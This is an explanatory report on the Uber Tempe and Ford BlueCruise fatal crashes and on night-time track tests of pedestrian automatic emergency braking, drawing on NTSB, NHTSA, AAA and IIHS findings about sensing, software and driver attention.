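The cameras may have been little help in classifying Herzberg. Uber's system combined cameras, radar and lidar to classify objects, but the record attributes every label it gave her to radar or lidar. She becomes visible in the system's forward camera recording only about 2 seconds before the impact. A daylight image might have helped the system settle on a classification earlier, and this is the most plausible way darkness contributed to the crash.

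### Lost tracking history

Misclassifying the pedestrian would have mattered less if the software had kept her past positions. It predicted an object's path from the object's past positions and a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to travel along that lane. The software assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary.

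Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions to predict a path. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the prediction went back to "stationary" at 4.2 seconds before impact and again at 2.6. Once a label had lasted a few tenths of a second, the software had some history again, but it also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It therefore predicted that the pedestrian would travel parallel to the SUV in the next lane, when she was walking across that lane.

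The software could have predicted the collision from the pedestrian's changing position alone, without knowing whether she was a person, a bicycle or a car. Marc Green, a human-factors expert, estimates in *Death By Uber 1* that she walked at an average of 6.3 feet (1.9 metres) per second. If her pace was steady, she moved 1.9 metres closer to the SUV's path between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact and had 8 metres left to walk. She would cover that distance in 4.2 seconds, just as the SUV arrived.

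Correctly labeling the victim as a pedestrian might not have been enough for the software to predict her path. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the investigation, explains that the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because Uber's engineers had not included crossing elsewhere among the possible goals. The software could still use such pedestrians' observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it classified them as pedestrians continuously.

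Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing mid-block, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs there directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk 380 feet to the north.

### A second without braking

When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Police tests found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 metres per second squared. At that rate, it would need about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph. Full braking might just have avoided her if the brakes had acted instantly, but brakes take a moment to build up force.

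Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, at which stopping takes about 27 metres. If avoiding a collision required harder braking, or a sudden enough change in braking, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the software gave no warning when the delay began.

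After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

Without the delay, the SUV would still have hit Herzberg at a little over 30 mph instead of 39, because the software also limited how quickly braking could increase. At that limit, 5 metres per second cubed, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. A correct prediction 4 seconds before impact would have helped more. The SUV could then have stopped by braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared, which is ordinary braking and would not have triggered the delay.

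The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have helped, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Because the simulation assumed perfect sensors, it can't show how well Volvo's camera would have worked in the dark. Better evidence comes from Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, which recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

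### The dashcam video

Tempe police released the video three days after the crash. Rand (2018) wrote in *Video shows moments before self-driving Uber car hit pedestrian* that Herzberg became visible in the footage only when the headlights reached her. According to Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019), the footage led the city's police chief and others to think the crash was unavoidable. The city's investigators later called the crash "entirely avoidable".

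The video came from a camera that Uber used to monitor its fleet, not from one that guided the car. Herzberg's white shoes appear about 2 seconds before the impact, followed by the bicycle's wheel rims. The NTSB concluded that the darkness and the camera's quality made the video unlikely to match what the operator could have seen. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than it appears in the video. A camera with limited dynamic range can record a dim road as black even where a person can see it well.

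Four days after the crash, police placed an officer of about the victim's height, in similar dark clothing, at the edge of the road with a bicycle. Another officer, driving the SUV, could see her from 637 feet (194 metres). In 2019, Wolf Technical Services, which Tempe police hired to study the lighting, found two to three times as much light as a driver needs to see colour and fine detail. It estimated that the operator could have recognised a person from 1,700 feet away, even without headlamps.

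Both distances are probably overestimates, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for, while a driver at 44 mph has less time and no warning. Green calls the police estimates of sight distance and reaction time badly flawed. Wolf found that all the street lamps were working, but the NTSB reports that one of the six near the site was out. The nearest lamps were 47 and 57 feet south of the impact, the direction the SUV came from, so they probably lit the side of Herzberg facing the SUV.

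Her dark coat and blue jeans made her harder to see. The bicycle's reflectors faced forwards and backwards along its frame, and its small headlight pointed across the road, so neither faced the SUV. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, the operator's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, describe the crossing point as "darkened", but they were arguing for their client, and their description conflicts with what investigators found at the site.

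NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The lower figure counts from when the SUV left a gentle curve, 243 feet (74 metres) from her, and seems cautious. NTSB calculated it by subtracting the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time before impact, but a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. By the same braking figures, a driver could have started braking as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact and still stopped before reaching her.

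### Darkness as a cause

The best evidence against darkness as the main cause is a test that Uber ran after the crash. Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software, which correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact. The software also predicted that she would cross the SUV's path, and it would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber had an interest in showing that its new software worked, and the test used a crash its engineers already knew about. But the same sensor data must have contained enough information to recognise her despite the dark.

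Most of the original software's other faults had nothing to do with light. Even at noon, it would have discarded the pedestrian's tracking history when her label changed, and it would have delayed braking in the same way. But in daylight the cameras might have kept the label steady, and those faults might then never have mattered. In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg listed darkness as a link in the chain of events. That seems fair, but darkness alone was not enough to cause the crash and did not make it unavoidable.

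The same scene would have been much harder for a car that relied on this camera alone. If its software had detected Herzberg only when she became visible in the recording, 2 seconds before impact, the car would have been about 39 metres away from her. Braking hard to a stop would have taken 21 of those metres, leaving less than a second to classify her, predict her path and start to brake.

### Probable cause and Uber's changes

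The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. Her phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers say she was only listening to it and was reading work messages on a second phone, as Uber required.

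The Board listed several contributing factors, but darkness was not one of them. The Board found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

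In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that the Board named the operator as the probable cause after explaining that people are bound to lose vigilance in her position, on a route she had completed 73 times. His objection is reasonable because Uber's design relied on her attention alone in an emergency, and Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash. Prosecutors found no crime by Uber, but the operator later agreed to plead guilty to endangerment.

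Uber stopped road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had made these changes:

- The software kept an object's past positions when its label changed.
- It could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked even if it could only soften an impact.
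- Braking could build up four times as fast.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, with Uber's radars moved to another frequency.
- Each car carried two operators, and a camera alerted the one in the driver's seat, and a supervisor, if that operator looked away for several seconds.

None of these changes was specific to night driving. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the braking delay, but that result came from driving at 25 mph or less, and the crash happened on a road where Uber had tested at 45 mph.

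## The 2024 Ford BlueCruise crashes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars on US highways at night, just over a week apart, and three people died. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways as long as they watch the road. Unlike the Uber car in Tempe, the Fords had no lidar and relied on a forward camera and radar to detect other vehicles.

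NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes. In both, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away before the impact. Much more is known about what the sensors detected in the second crash, in Philadelphia, because the Ford's BlueCruise computer saved its final two seconds of data.

### Two seconds of data from Philadelphia

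At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Mach-E travelling at 72.4 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 struck a Hyundai Elantra. The Elantra's driver had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius to help. He was getting out of his car, and the Prius driver was standing beside it. Both men died. The crash happened in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, although no workers were there.

The table shows what the software recorded after combining the camera and radar data.

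| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Vehicle ahead | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 | Moving, 71 m ahead and 4.7 m to the right | None |
| 1.8 | 71.0 | Moving, 71 m ahead and 5.1 m to the right | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7 to 71.5 | None | None |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | Stationary, 15 m ahead | None |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | Stationary, 8 m ahead | None |
| 0 | 72.3 | Stationary, at the point of impact | Collision warning requested |

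The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. At 2.0 seconds it was in the centre lane, slightly beyond the Elantra, which was 64 metres from the Ford. The computer saves data only on the vehicle ahead in the Ford's own lane, so the software could have been tracking the Elantra as well without leaving a record. But that can't explain why the computer recorded no vehicle during the next second, as the gap to the Elantra shrank from about 51 metres to 19.

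The software requested the collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help, and the NTSB could not establish whether the driver received it. It never requested emergency braking, which required a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The recorded confidence was 0 throughout. The camera alone never reported a threat, although its checks for a blocked view found nothing wrong. The NTSB concluded that the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar.

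The computer also saved one 160-by-120-pixel camera image per second. The image from 1 second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 metres ahead, with its rear lamps either lit or reflecting the Ford's headlights, and what looks like a person beside it. Enough light had reached the camera by then to form a recognisable picture of the car, so the software probably failed to recognise it at that distance. The image from a second earlier shows only lights or reflectors in the distance. The software may have had a sharper picture than these saved images.

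The Elantra was also between two street lamps, one 52 metres before it and the other 35 metres beyond, and police photographs show little direct light there. According to the owner's manual, Ford's pedestrian detection works only up to 50 mph, so recognising the person beside the car would not have helped.

### Stopping from 72 mph

A car that brakes at a constant rate needs a distance of

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

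At 72.4 mph (32.4 metres per second) and a deceleration of 9 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 32.4² / 18, or about 58 metres. The Ford covered that distance in 1.8 seconds at its initial speed, so to stop in time it had to be braking fully at least 1.8 seconds before impact. The software detected the Elantra when it was 15 metres away.

The next table shows how much full braking could have achieved from 15 metres away, ignoring the moment brakes take to build up force.

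| Speed (mph) | Stopping distance | Impact speed if braking began at 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 22 m | 26 mph |
| 65 | 47 m | 54 mph |
| 72.4 | 58 m | 62 mph |

At the speed limit, detection at 15 metres would still have been too late to avoid the crash, but the impact would have been far less severe. The 65 mph row matters because Ford's optional speed control, which reads speed limit signs, lets drivers set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. The Ford was travelling faster than that, so the NTSB inferred that the feature was off.

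The Genesis may have left the Ford very little time to detect the Elantra. With no traffic in the way, the road's shape allowed a view of at least 160 metres, or about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed. But if the Genesis hid the Elantra until 2 seconds before impact, the software had only about 0.2 seconds to recognise the stopped car and start full braking. The NTSB couldn't determine when the Genesis changed lanes, because the saved data begin too late. The camera may have failed partly because another car blocked its view, which can also happen in daylight.

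### Why radar alone doesn't trigger braking

Radar is much better at finding moving vehicles than stationary ones, so it may not make up for a camera's failures at night. It measures how fast an object is approaching, and everything fixed to the ground approaches at the speed of the car carrying the radar. A vehicle moving at 50 mph stands out because it approaches at a different speed. A stopped car approaches at the same speed as a sign, a bridge or a crash barrier, so speed alone doesn't distinguish it from them.

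Measuring speed more precisely barely helps. A sign 100 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side of the car's path approaches at 99.9% of the car's speed. For the Ford, that is only 0.04 metres per second slower than a stopped car in its lane would approach.

Radar also locates objects coarsely. A radar that can separate objects only if they are at least 4 degrees apart will merge objects less than 7 metres apart, almost the width of two lanes, when they are 100 metres away. Many car radars also measure height poorly, so a bridge over the road can look like an obstacle on it.

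To keep a car from braking hard for a bridge, engineers often require the camera to confirm what the radar has found. Suppose that in a given period the radar has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting a false obstacle and the camera has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If their errors are independent, the chance that both report one is 1 in 100,000. But the pair also misses every real obstacle that either sensor misses. If the radar detects 95% of stopped cars day and night, and the camera detects 95% by day and 60% at night, together they confirm about 90% by day and 57% at night, because the car can't use radar detections that the camera doesn't confirm.

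These numbers are only illustrative, and real systems combine confidence levels in more complicated ways. But the NTSB gives the same explanation for the missing response in Philadelphia, which is that the software may not have treated a radar signal alone as enough to trigger emergency braking. Ford's collision warning has a lower threshold than its braking, since a false warning does less harm than a sudden stop in traffic.

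Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignores any vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the threshold as 62 mph. Ford told investigators that at high speeds the car must act on objects farther away, where false detections of stopped vehicles are more likely. Both Fords were going faster than 65 mph, so the cruise control would not have slowed for the stopped cars even in daylight, and emergency braking was the only automatic protection.

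### A lit road in San Antonio

The San Antonio crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024. A Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10, where the limit was 70 mph, when it hit a stationary 1999 Honda CR-V and killed the Honda's driver.

Conditions were much better than in Philadelphia. Street lamps stood about 80 metres apart along the centre of the highway, and the NTSB judged that they lit all the lanes adequately. The road was straight, with a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet (about 400 metres) away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. By the same braking calculation, the Ford needed 62 metres to stop. No vehicle seems to have blocked the Ford's view, because the driver ahead estimated that she had changed lanes to avoid the Honda 5 to 15 seconds before the crash.

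She told investigators the Honda's lights were off, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. The final report finds that at least some were probably on. Police video shows its tail lamps lit and a hazard lamp flashing after the crash, and a stretched bulb filament indicates a brake or parking light was on at impact.

Darkness alone is therefore a weak explanation for this crash. It could still have contributed, because the NTSB judged the lighting for human drivers, and a camera might have recorded the Honda as a dim shape among bright lamps.

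The question can't be settled because the Ford's BlueCruise computer recorded no camera images, radar detections, confidence levels or other data about the crash. Ford suggested that the computer had lost power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, and the NTSB couldn't determine why nothing was recorded. The airbag computer recorded only that emergency braking was switched on and that the system sent no braking request. The camera may have missed the Honda, or both sensors may have detected it with too little confidence for the car to brake.

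### What Ford expected of its system

Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect emergency braking based on current radar and cameras to respond with enough confidence in conditions like these, citing high speed, a stationary vehicle, manoeuvres by nearby vehicles and darkness. It said the whole industry shares these limits. Ford has an interest in presenting the failure as normal for the technology, but its statement also means that it sold a hands-free highway system without expecting the emergency braking to stop for a stationary car there at night.

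The owner's manual doesn't explain that cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at high speed. It warns of limited detection of "vehicles at night without tail lights" but also states that the system can detect stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum.

The NTSB concluded that the crashes were likely outside the capabilities of Ford's warning and braking systems. It compared the crashes with the tests that safety organisations used when Ford built the cars, and did not run track tests of its own. For a stopped vehicle, US government tests went up to 45 mph for warnings and 25 mph for braking, and the European programme's tests reached about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in these tests, but they provide no evidence that it could stop from over 70 mph in any light. However, a federal braking standard issued later in 2024, after the crashes, covers similar conditions.

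AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that the NTSB found even the latest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes, but this conclusion isn't among the Board's 20 written findings.

### Overreliance and the probable causes

When the sensors fail, partial automation depends on the driver. The San Antonio driver had time to respond, since he needed about 112 metres to stop, including 1.5 seconds to react, and had a clear view for more than three times that distance. But in the last 5 seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for only 1 second, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He spent the rest looking at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station.

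BlueCruise's driver-monitoring camera alerted the driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. It issued an alert when a driver looked away for 5 continuous seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. During the final 5 seconds, the system classified him as attentive.

The system also classified the Philadelphia driver as attentive. An image from 2 seconds before impact shows her facing forward and holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person look at a phone in that position, the system recorded him as looking at the windscreen. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired.

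The NTSB found that both drivers relied too heavily on the automation, which means using it without properly monitoring it or in situations it wasn't designed for. Familiarity with a system can encourage this overreliance, which resembles the automation complacency the NTSB cited in the Tempe crash. In a survey cited by the NTSB (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), owners of cars with partial automation were more likely to do other things while using it than during ordinary driving, and believed it was safer to do so then.

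Brief glances at the road are a poor safeguard when hazards are rare. In a laboratory experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), which the NTSB cites, people watching short clips of road scenes missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the clips contained one.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash:

- **San Antonio:** The driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, because he relied too much on BlueCruise. The inability of Ford's system to detect and respond to the Honda contributed. So did the Honda's position in the lane, where its driver may have stopped because he was drunk.
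- **Philadelphia:** The driver was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone, as a result of overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Driving about 27 mph over the limit contributed. So did Ford's failure to link its speed control properly to BlueCruise, which allowed her to travel that fast in a work zone.

The NTSB listed the system's failure to detect a stopped car as a contributing factor only in the San Antonio crash, although the evidence of that failure is much stronger in Philadelphia. It may have given more weight to the driver's speed in the Philadelphia crash. At 45 mph, the Ford would have needed less than half the distance to stop, and its cruise control and pedestrian detection would both have been within their operating speed limits. The NTSB concluded that at that speed the car would have been more likely to warn the driver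 sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

The Board asked Ford to keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to restrict speeding. It also asked for driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances away and can tell whether the driver is looking at a phone or the road. These changes would make the car less dependent on the camera's ability to recognise a stopped car at night, but would not improve that ability.

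### NHTSA's investigation

NHTSA opened its own investigation in April 2024 after confirming that BlueCruise was on in both crashes (NHTSA, *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise*, 2024). In January 2025, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 129,000 Mach-Es. By then it knew of four crashes in which a Mach-E collided with a vehicle or object in its lane, including the two fatal ones.

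NHTSA also reviewed 2,004 non-crash reports from a wider group of Ford and Lincoln cars. Many owners complained that cruise control hadn't slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle, so they had to brake hard or the car's collision-avoidance system had to intervene. The agency concluded that limits on detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be factors in the crashes and in several near misses. This finding doesn't separate the effect of darkness from that of speed.

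In June 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* requested a technical assessment from Ford of how BlueCruise's response to a hazard depends on the surrounding light, the closing speed, the angle of the vehicle ahead, and whether that vehicle's tail lamps or hazard lights are on. Ford also had to supply the test data behind its answers and explain whether BlueCruise restricts its own operation in low light. After the NTSB's meeting in March 2026, CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight* still referred to ongoing federal investigations.

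## Track tests of pedestrian braking at night

Investigators of the crashes in Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia could only estimate how the cars would have behaved in better light. On a test track, researchers can repeat the same approach to a pedestrian and change only the light or the pedestrian's clothes. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, and IIHS, the US insurers' research group, have done this with pedestrian automatic emergency braking (pedestrian AEB), which brakes when it calculates that the car is about to hit a pedestrian.

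In these tests, the car has to record the pedestrian, recognise them, predict a collision, decide to brake and slow down in time. A fault in any of these steps could cause a collision. Comparing the same car's results by day and by night helps to separate perception faults from the others, since the brakes work equally well in the dark.

### The same four models in 2019 and 2025

For AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), testers drove four midsize saloons at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. They used low beams on a track with no street lighting and made four runs with each car. None of the cars gave a warning or braked in any of the 16 runs.

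Even in daylight at 20 mph, the same cars avoided the crossing dummy in only 40% of runs. The owner's manuals for all four cars warned that the system might not detect pedestrians at night.

AAA repeated the night test for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), using a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 versions of the other three models. The dummy wore ordinary, non-reflective clothes and started 4 metres to one side of the car's path. It walked at 3.1 mph, timed so that the car would hit it unless the car slowed. If the car gave a warning, the driver lifted off the accelerator within half a second but did not brake or steer. AAA also ran the same test by day, and this time did five runs per car in each condition.

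| Model | Avoided at night, 2019 | Avoided at night, 2025 | Avoided by day, 2025 | Average warning distance by day, 2025 | Average warning distance at night, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 22.0 m | 22.3 m |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 25.2 m | 25.5 m |
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 18.0 m | 9.5 m |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 18.5 m | 10.8 m |

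The warning distances are the best evidence about perception, because a car warns before it brakes. Darkness made no difference to the warning distance for the Camry or the Tesla at this range, but roughly halved it for the Accord and the Malibu. The true loss was larger, because the night averages leave out two Accord runs and one Malibu run in which the car gave no warning.

Late detection leaves little room to stop. From 25 mph, a car needs about 7 metres to stop under full braking. In one night run, the Accord began braking 5.9 metres from the dummy and hit it at 11 mph. In two others, it began braking 8.9 and 9.9 metres away and stopped in time.

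The Tesla's daytime result shows that a count of collisions can be misleading. By day the car warned in all five runs, at 24 to 27 metres, but never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only because its electric motor acts as a gentle brake when the driver lifts off the accelerator, and it hit the dummy twice at about 16 mph. At night it warned at the same distances and braked hard every time. The car had detected the dummy in both conditions, so its daytime collisions came from a step after detection.

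Even a perfect score reflects performance only at short distances. The dummy started to move about 3.6 seconds before the planned impact, when the car was 40 metres away, so the software had little need to react before then. With the 10,000-candela headlamp and 2,000-pixel focal length used in earlier examples, the dummy receives 16 lux at 25 metres and appears about 145 pixels tall. At 58 metres, the distance the Ford in Philadelphia needed to stop, it would receive 3 lux and appear about 60 pixels tall.

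### What the 60% average means

The four models avoided the pedestrian in none of their night-time runs in 2019 and in 12 of 20 (60%) in 2025. All four improved, and the overall change is far too large to be due to chance.

The 60% average is a poor estimate for new cars in general, however, because AAA chose the models to match its earlier test, not to represent the cars on sale. It also doesn't describe any of the four cars tested, which avoided the dummy in 100%, 80%, 40% and 20% of their runs. Replacing the Malibu with a second car as good as the Camry would have raised the average to 80%, and replacing the Camry with a second car as poor as the Malibu would have lowered it to 40%.

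Five runs are also too few to estimate a single car's reliability precisely. The Camry succeeded in all five, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 48% to 100%. Runs on one dry track leave out rain, oncoming headlights and pedestrians who walk unpredictably.

Counting avoided collisions also ignores the speed of the collisions that did occur. The Malibu hit the dummy at 7, 13, 22 and 24 mph. A pedestrian would be much more likely to survive an impact at 7 mph than at 24 mph.

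### Black, white and reflective clothing

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester for IIHS. They ran the tests at 25 mph with an adult dummy crossing the vehicle's path, and varied the dummy's clothes and the street lighting.

The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, all white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The jacket and strips were retroreflective, meaning they send light back towards its source and so look very bright in a car's headlights. Light towers supplied an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crosswalk. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The cars used low beams in every condition, and also high beams in extra runs with the all-black outfit on the unlit track.

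The table gives the average speed reductions from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A reduction of 100% means the car stopped before reaching the dummy.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% | – |
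| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% | 68% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% | – |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% | – |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | – |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2%. The Forester's 2% was a single collision, which implies about 50 runs per car, or roughly four for each combination of clothing and light.

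Reflective strips reduced braking the most. At 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed by 84% before reaching a dummy in black, but it didn't slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips over the black clothes. The CR-V's speed reduction fell from 39% to 0% with either the strips or the jacket. With low beams on the unlit track, the CR-V didn't slow for any outfit, so those runs can't show whether reflective clothing reduced its braking.

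The jacket helped the CX-5 on the unlit track and at 10 lux, but at 20 lux the car slowed less for the jacket than for plain black clothing.

Some of the other differences are less dramatic than they look, because a small delay in braking greatly changes the speed reduction. At 25 mph, a car that brakes fully over the last 3.5 metres loses 30% of its speed, and one that brakes over the last 6.7 metres loses 84%. At that speed, a car covers the extra 3.2 metres in less than 0.3 seconds. If every run was close to its average, the CX-5 needed to detect the pedestrian only about nine camera frames sooner, at 30 frames per second, to achieve its improvement for black clothing at 20 lux. A delay of less than a tenth of a second would be enough to produce the CR-V's odd drop from 95% to 62% for white clothing as the lighting doubled.

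The zeros are harder to dismiss because they appeared for both cars at every light level when the dummy wore strips. Those systems either never recognised the dummy or recognised it too late to brake.

### High-visibility workwear

Road workers wear reflective bands together with bright fluorescent fabric, but Kidd and Spivey's dummy did not wear the two together. AAA tested the combination in 2025, using a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material that meet Class 3, a US standard for high-visibility clothing. The rest of the test stayed the same.

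| Model | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, workwear | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, workwear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The average number of avoided collisions across the four cars rose from 12 to 13 at night, even though the Accord did worse. It warned and braked in three of the five runs with ordinary clothes, but did neither in any run with workwear.

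That change alone could be chance. If the clothing made no difference, all three of the Accord's responses would fall in the runs with ordinary clothes about one time in 12. But the 2023 CR-V, also a Honda, had failed in the same way with both kinds of reflective clothing, and the two cars may share software with the same weakness. The Malibu's improvement from one to three could easily be chance.

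### Why reflective clothing might hide a person

IIHS says the reason for these failures isn't clear. Kidd suggests that the moving strips probably confounded the cars' sensors, although the same movement helps human drivers recognise a walking person. Neither programme reports what the cars' software detected, so the possible explanations are based on which outfits led to failures.

Saturation could explain why the Honda failed with both the jacket and the strips, but it is a weak explanation for the Mazda CX-5's results. Reflective material could overload the camera's pixels, spread glare over the rest of the body or make the camera shorten its exposure. A jacket has much more reflective surface than a set of strips, so it should do more harm. For the CX-5 it did less, and on the unlit track it helped.

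The strips could also break up the outline of the body, leaving a few bright bars with darkness between them. This fits the CX-5's results better, because a jacket keeps the shape of a torso. But it can't be the whole explanation, because at 20 lux the CX-5 had enough light to respond to the black clothes alone, and the strips didn't remove any of that light.

A detector may have mistaken the strips on the dummy for a road sign, marker post or traffic cone, which often carry reflective material. Few training images are likely to show a person as a set of bright bars.

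In AAA's daytime runs, all four cars did at least as well when the dummy wore workwear as when it wore ordinary clothes, so the workwear's unusual colour and cut weren't enough to cause a failure. The problem appeared only in the dark, when headlights made the reflective material glow. A useful next test would put plain white tape on the dummy in the same pattern as the reflective strips, which would keep the broken outline but remove most of the brightness.

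### Separating perception from braking

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes tests of eight small SUVs on a dark, covered track. Most of the seven with cameras did worse than in daylight. On average, cars that would have earned the top daytime rating of "superior" fell one level to "advanced" with high beams and two levels to "basic" with low beams. The eighth, the Volkswagen Taos, relied on radar alone and did about as well in the dark as by day. The decline in the other cars must therefore come mainly from their cameras and the software that processes the images.

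The Taos was also the worst of the eight by day, so radar alone did not solve the problem. The two cars that did best at night, a Toyota C-HR and a Ford Bronco Sport, combined a camera with radar. But three other cars with the same combination did no better than the two that had only cameras.

Braking depends on where the light falls as well as how much there is. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, switching from low to high beams raised the speed reduction for a dummy in black clothing from 0% to 40% in the CR-V and from 30% to 68% in the CX-5. White clothing with low beams helped much less, with reductions of 0% and 38%, even though white cloth might reflect 16 times as much light as black cloth (80% versus 5%). This is probably because low beams mostly light the legs while high beams light the whole body, and these detectors seem to need a complete human shape as well as enough light. With 10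 lux of overhead light, the CR-V nearly stopped for the dummy in white.

Better headlights didn't guarantee better braking, however. In the 2022 tests, the two cars that did worst on low beams both had headlights that IIHS rates as good. The C-HR beat every other car on low beams even when it had poor headlights, so its software or sensors must have made better use of the available light.

The Forester's near-perfect record in the clothing study may also come from its sensors. Subaru's system has two cameras and can measure distance by comparing their images. It could detect an upright object in the road without first recognising a person, which would make clothing matter less. Two cameras alone aren't enough, though, because the 2019 Forester was only average in the dark.

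### Pedestrian crashes on real roads

A track test can show that a system fails in a given situation, but not how many crashes the system prevents. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) estimated this from police reports in 18 US states between 2017 and 2020. It compared otherwise similar cars with and without pedestrian AEB, using models from the 2017 to 2020 model years on which the system was optional. The cars had been in 1,483 pedestrian crashes.

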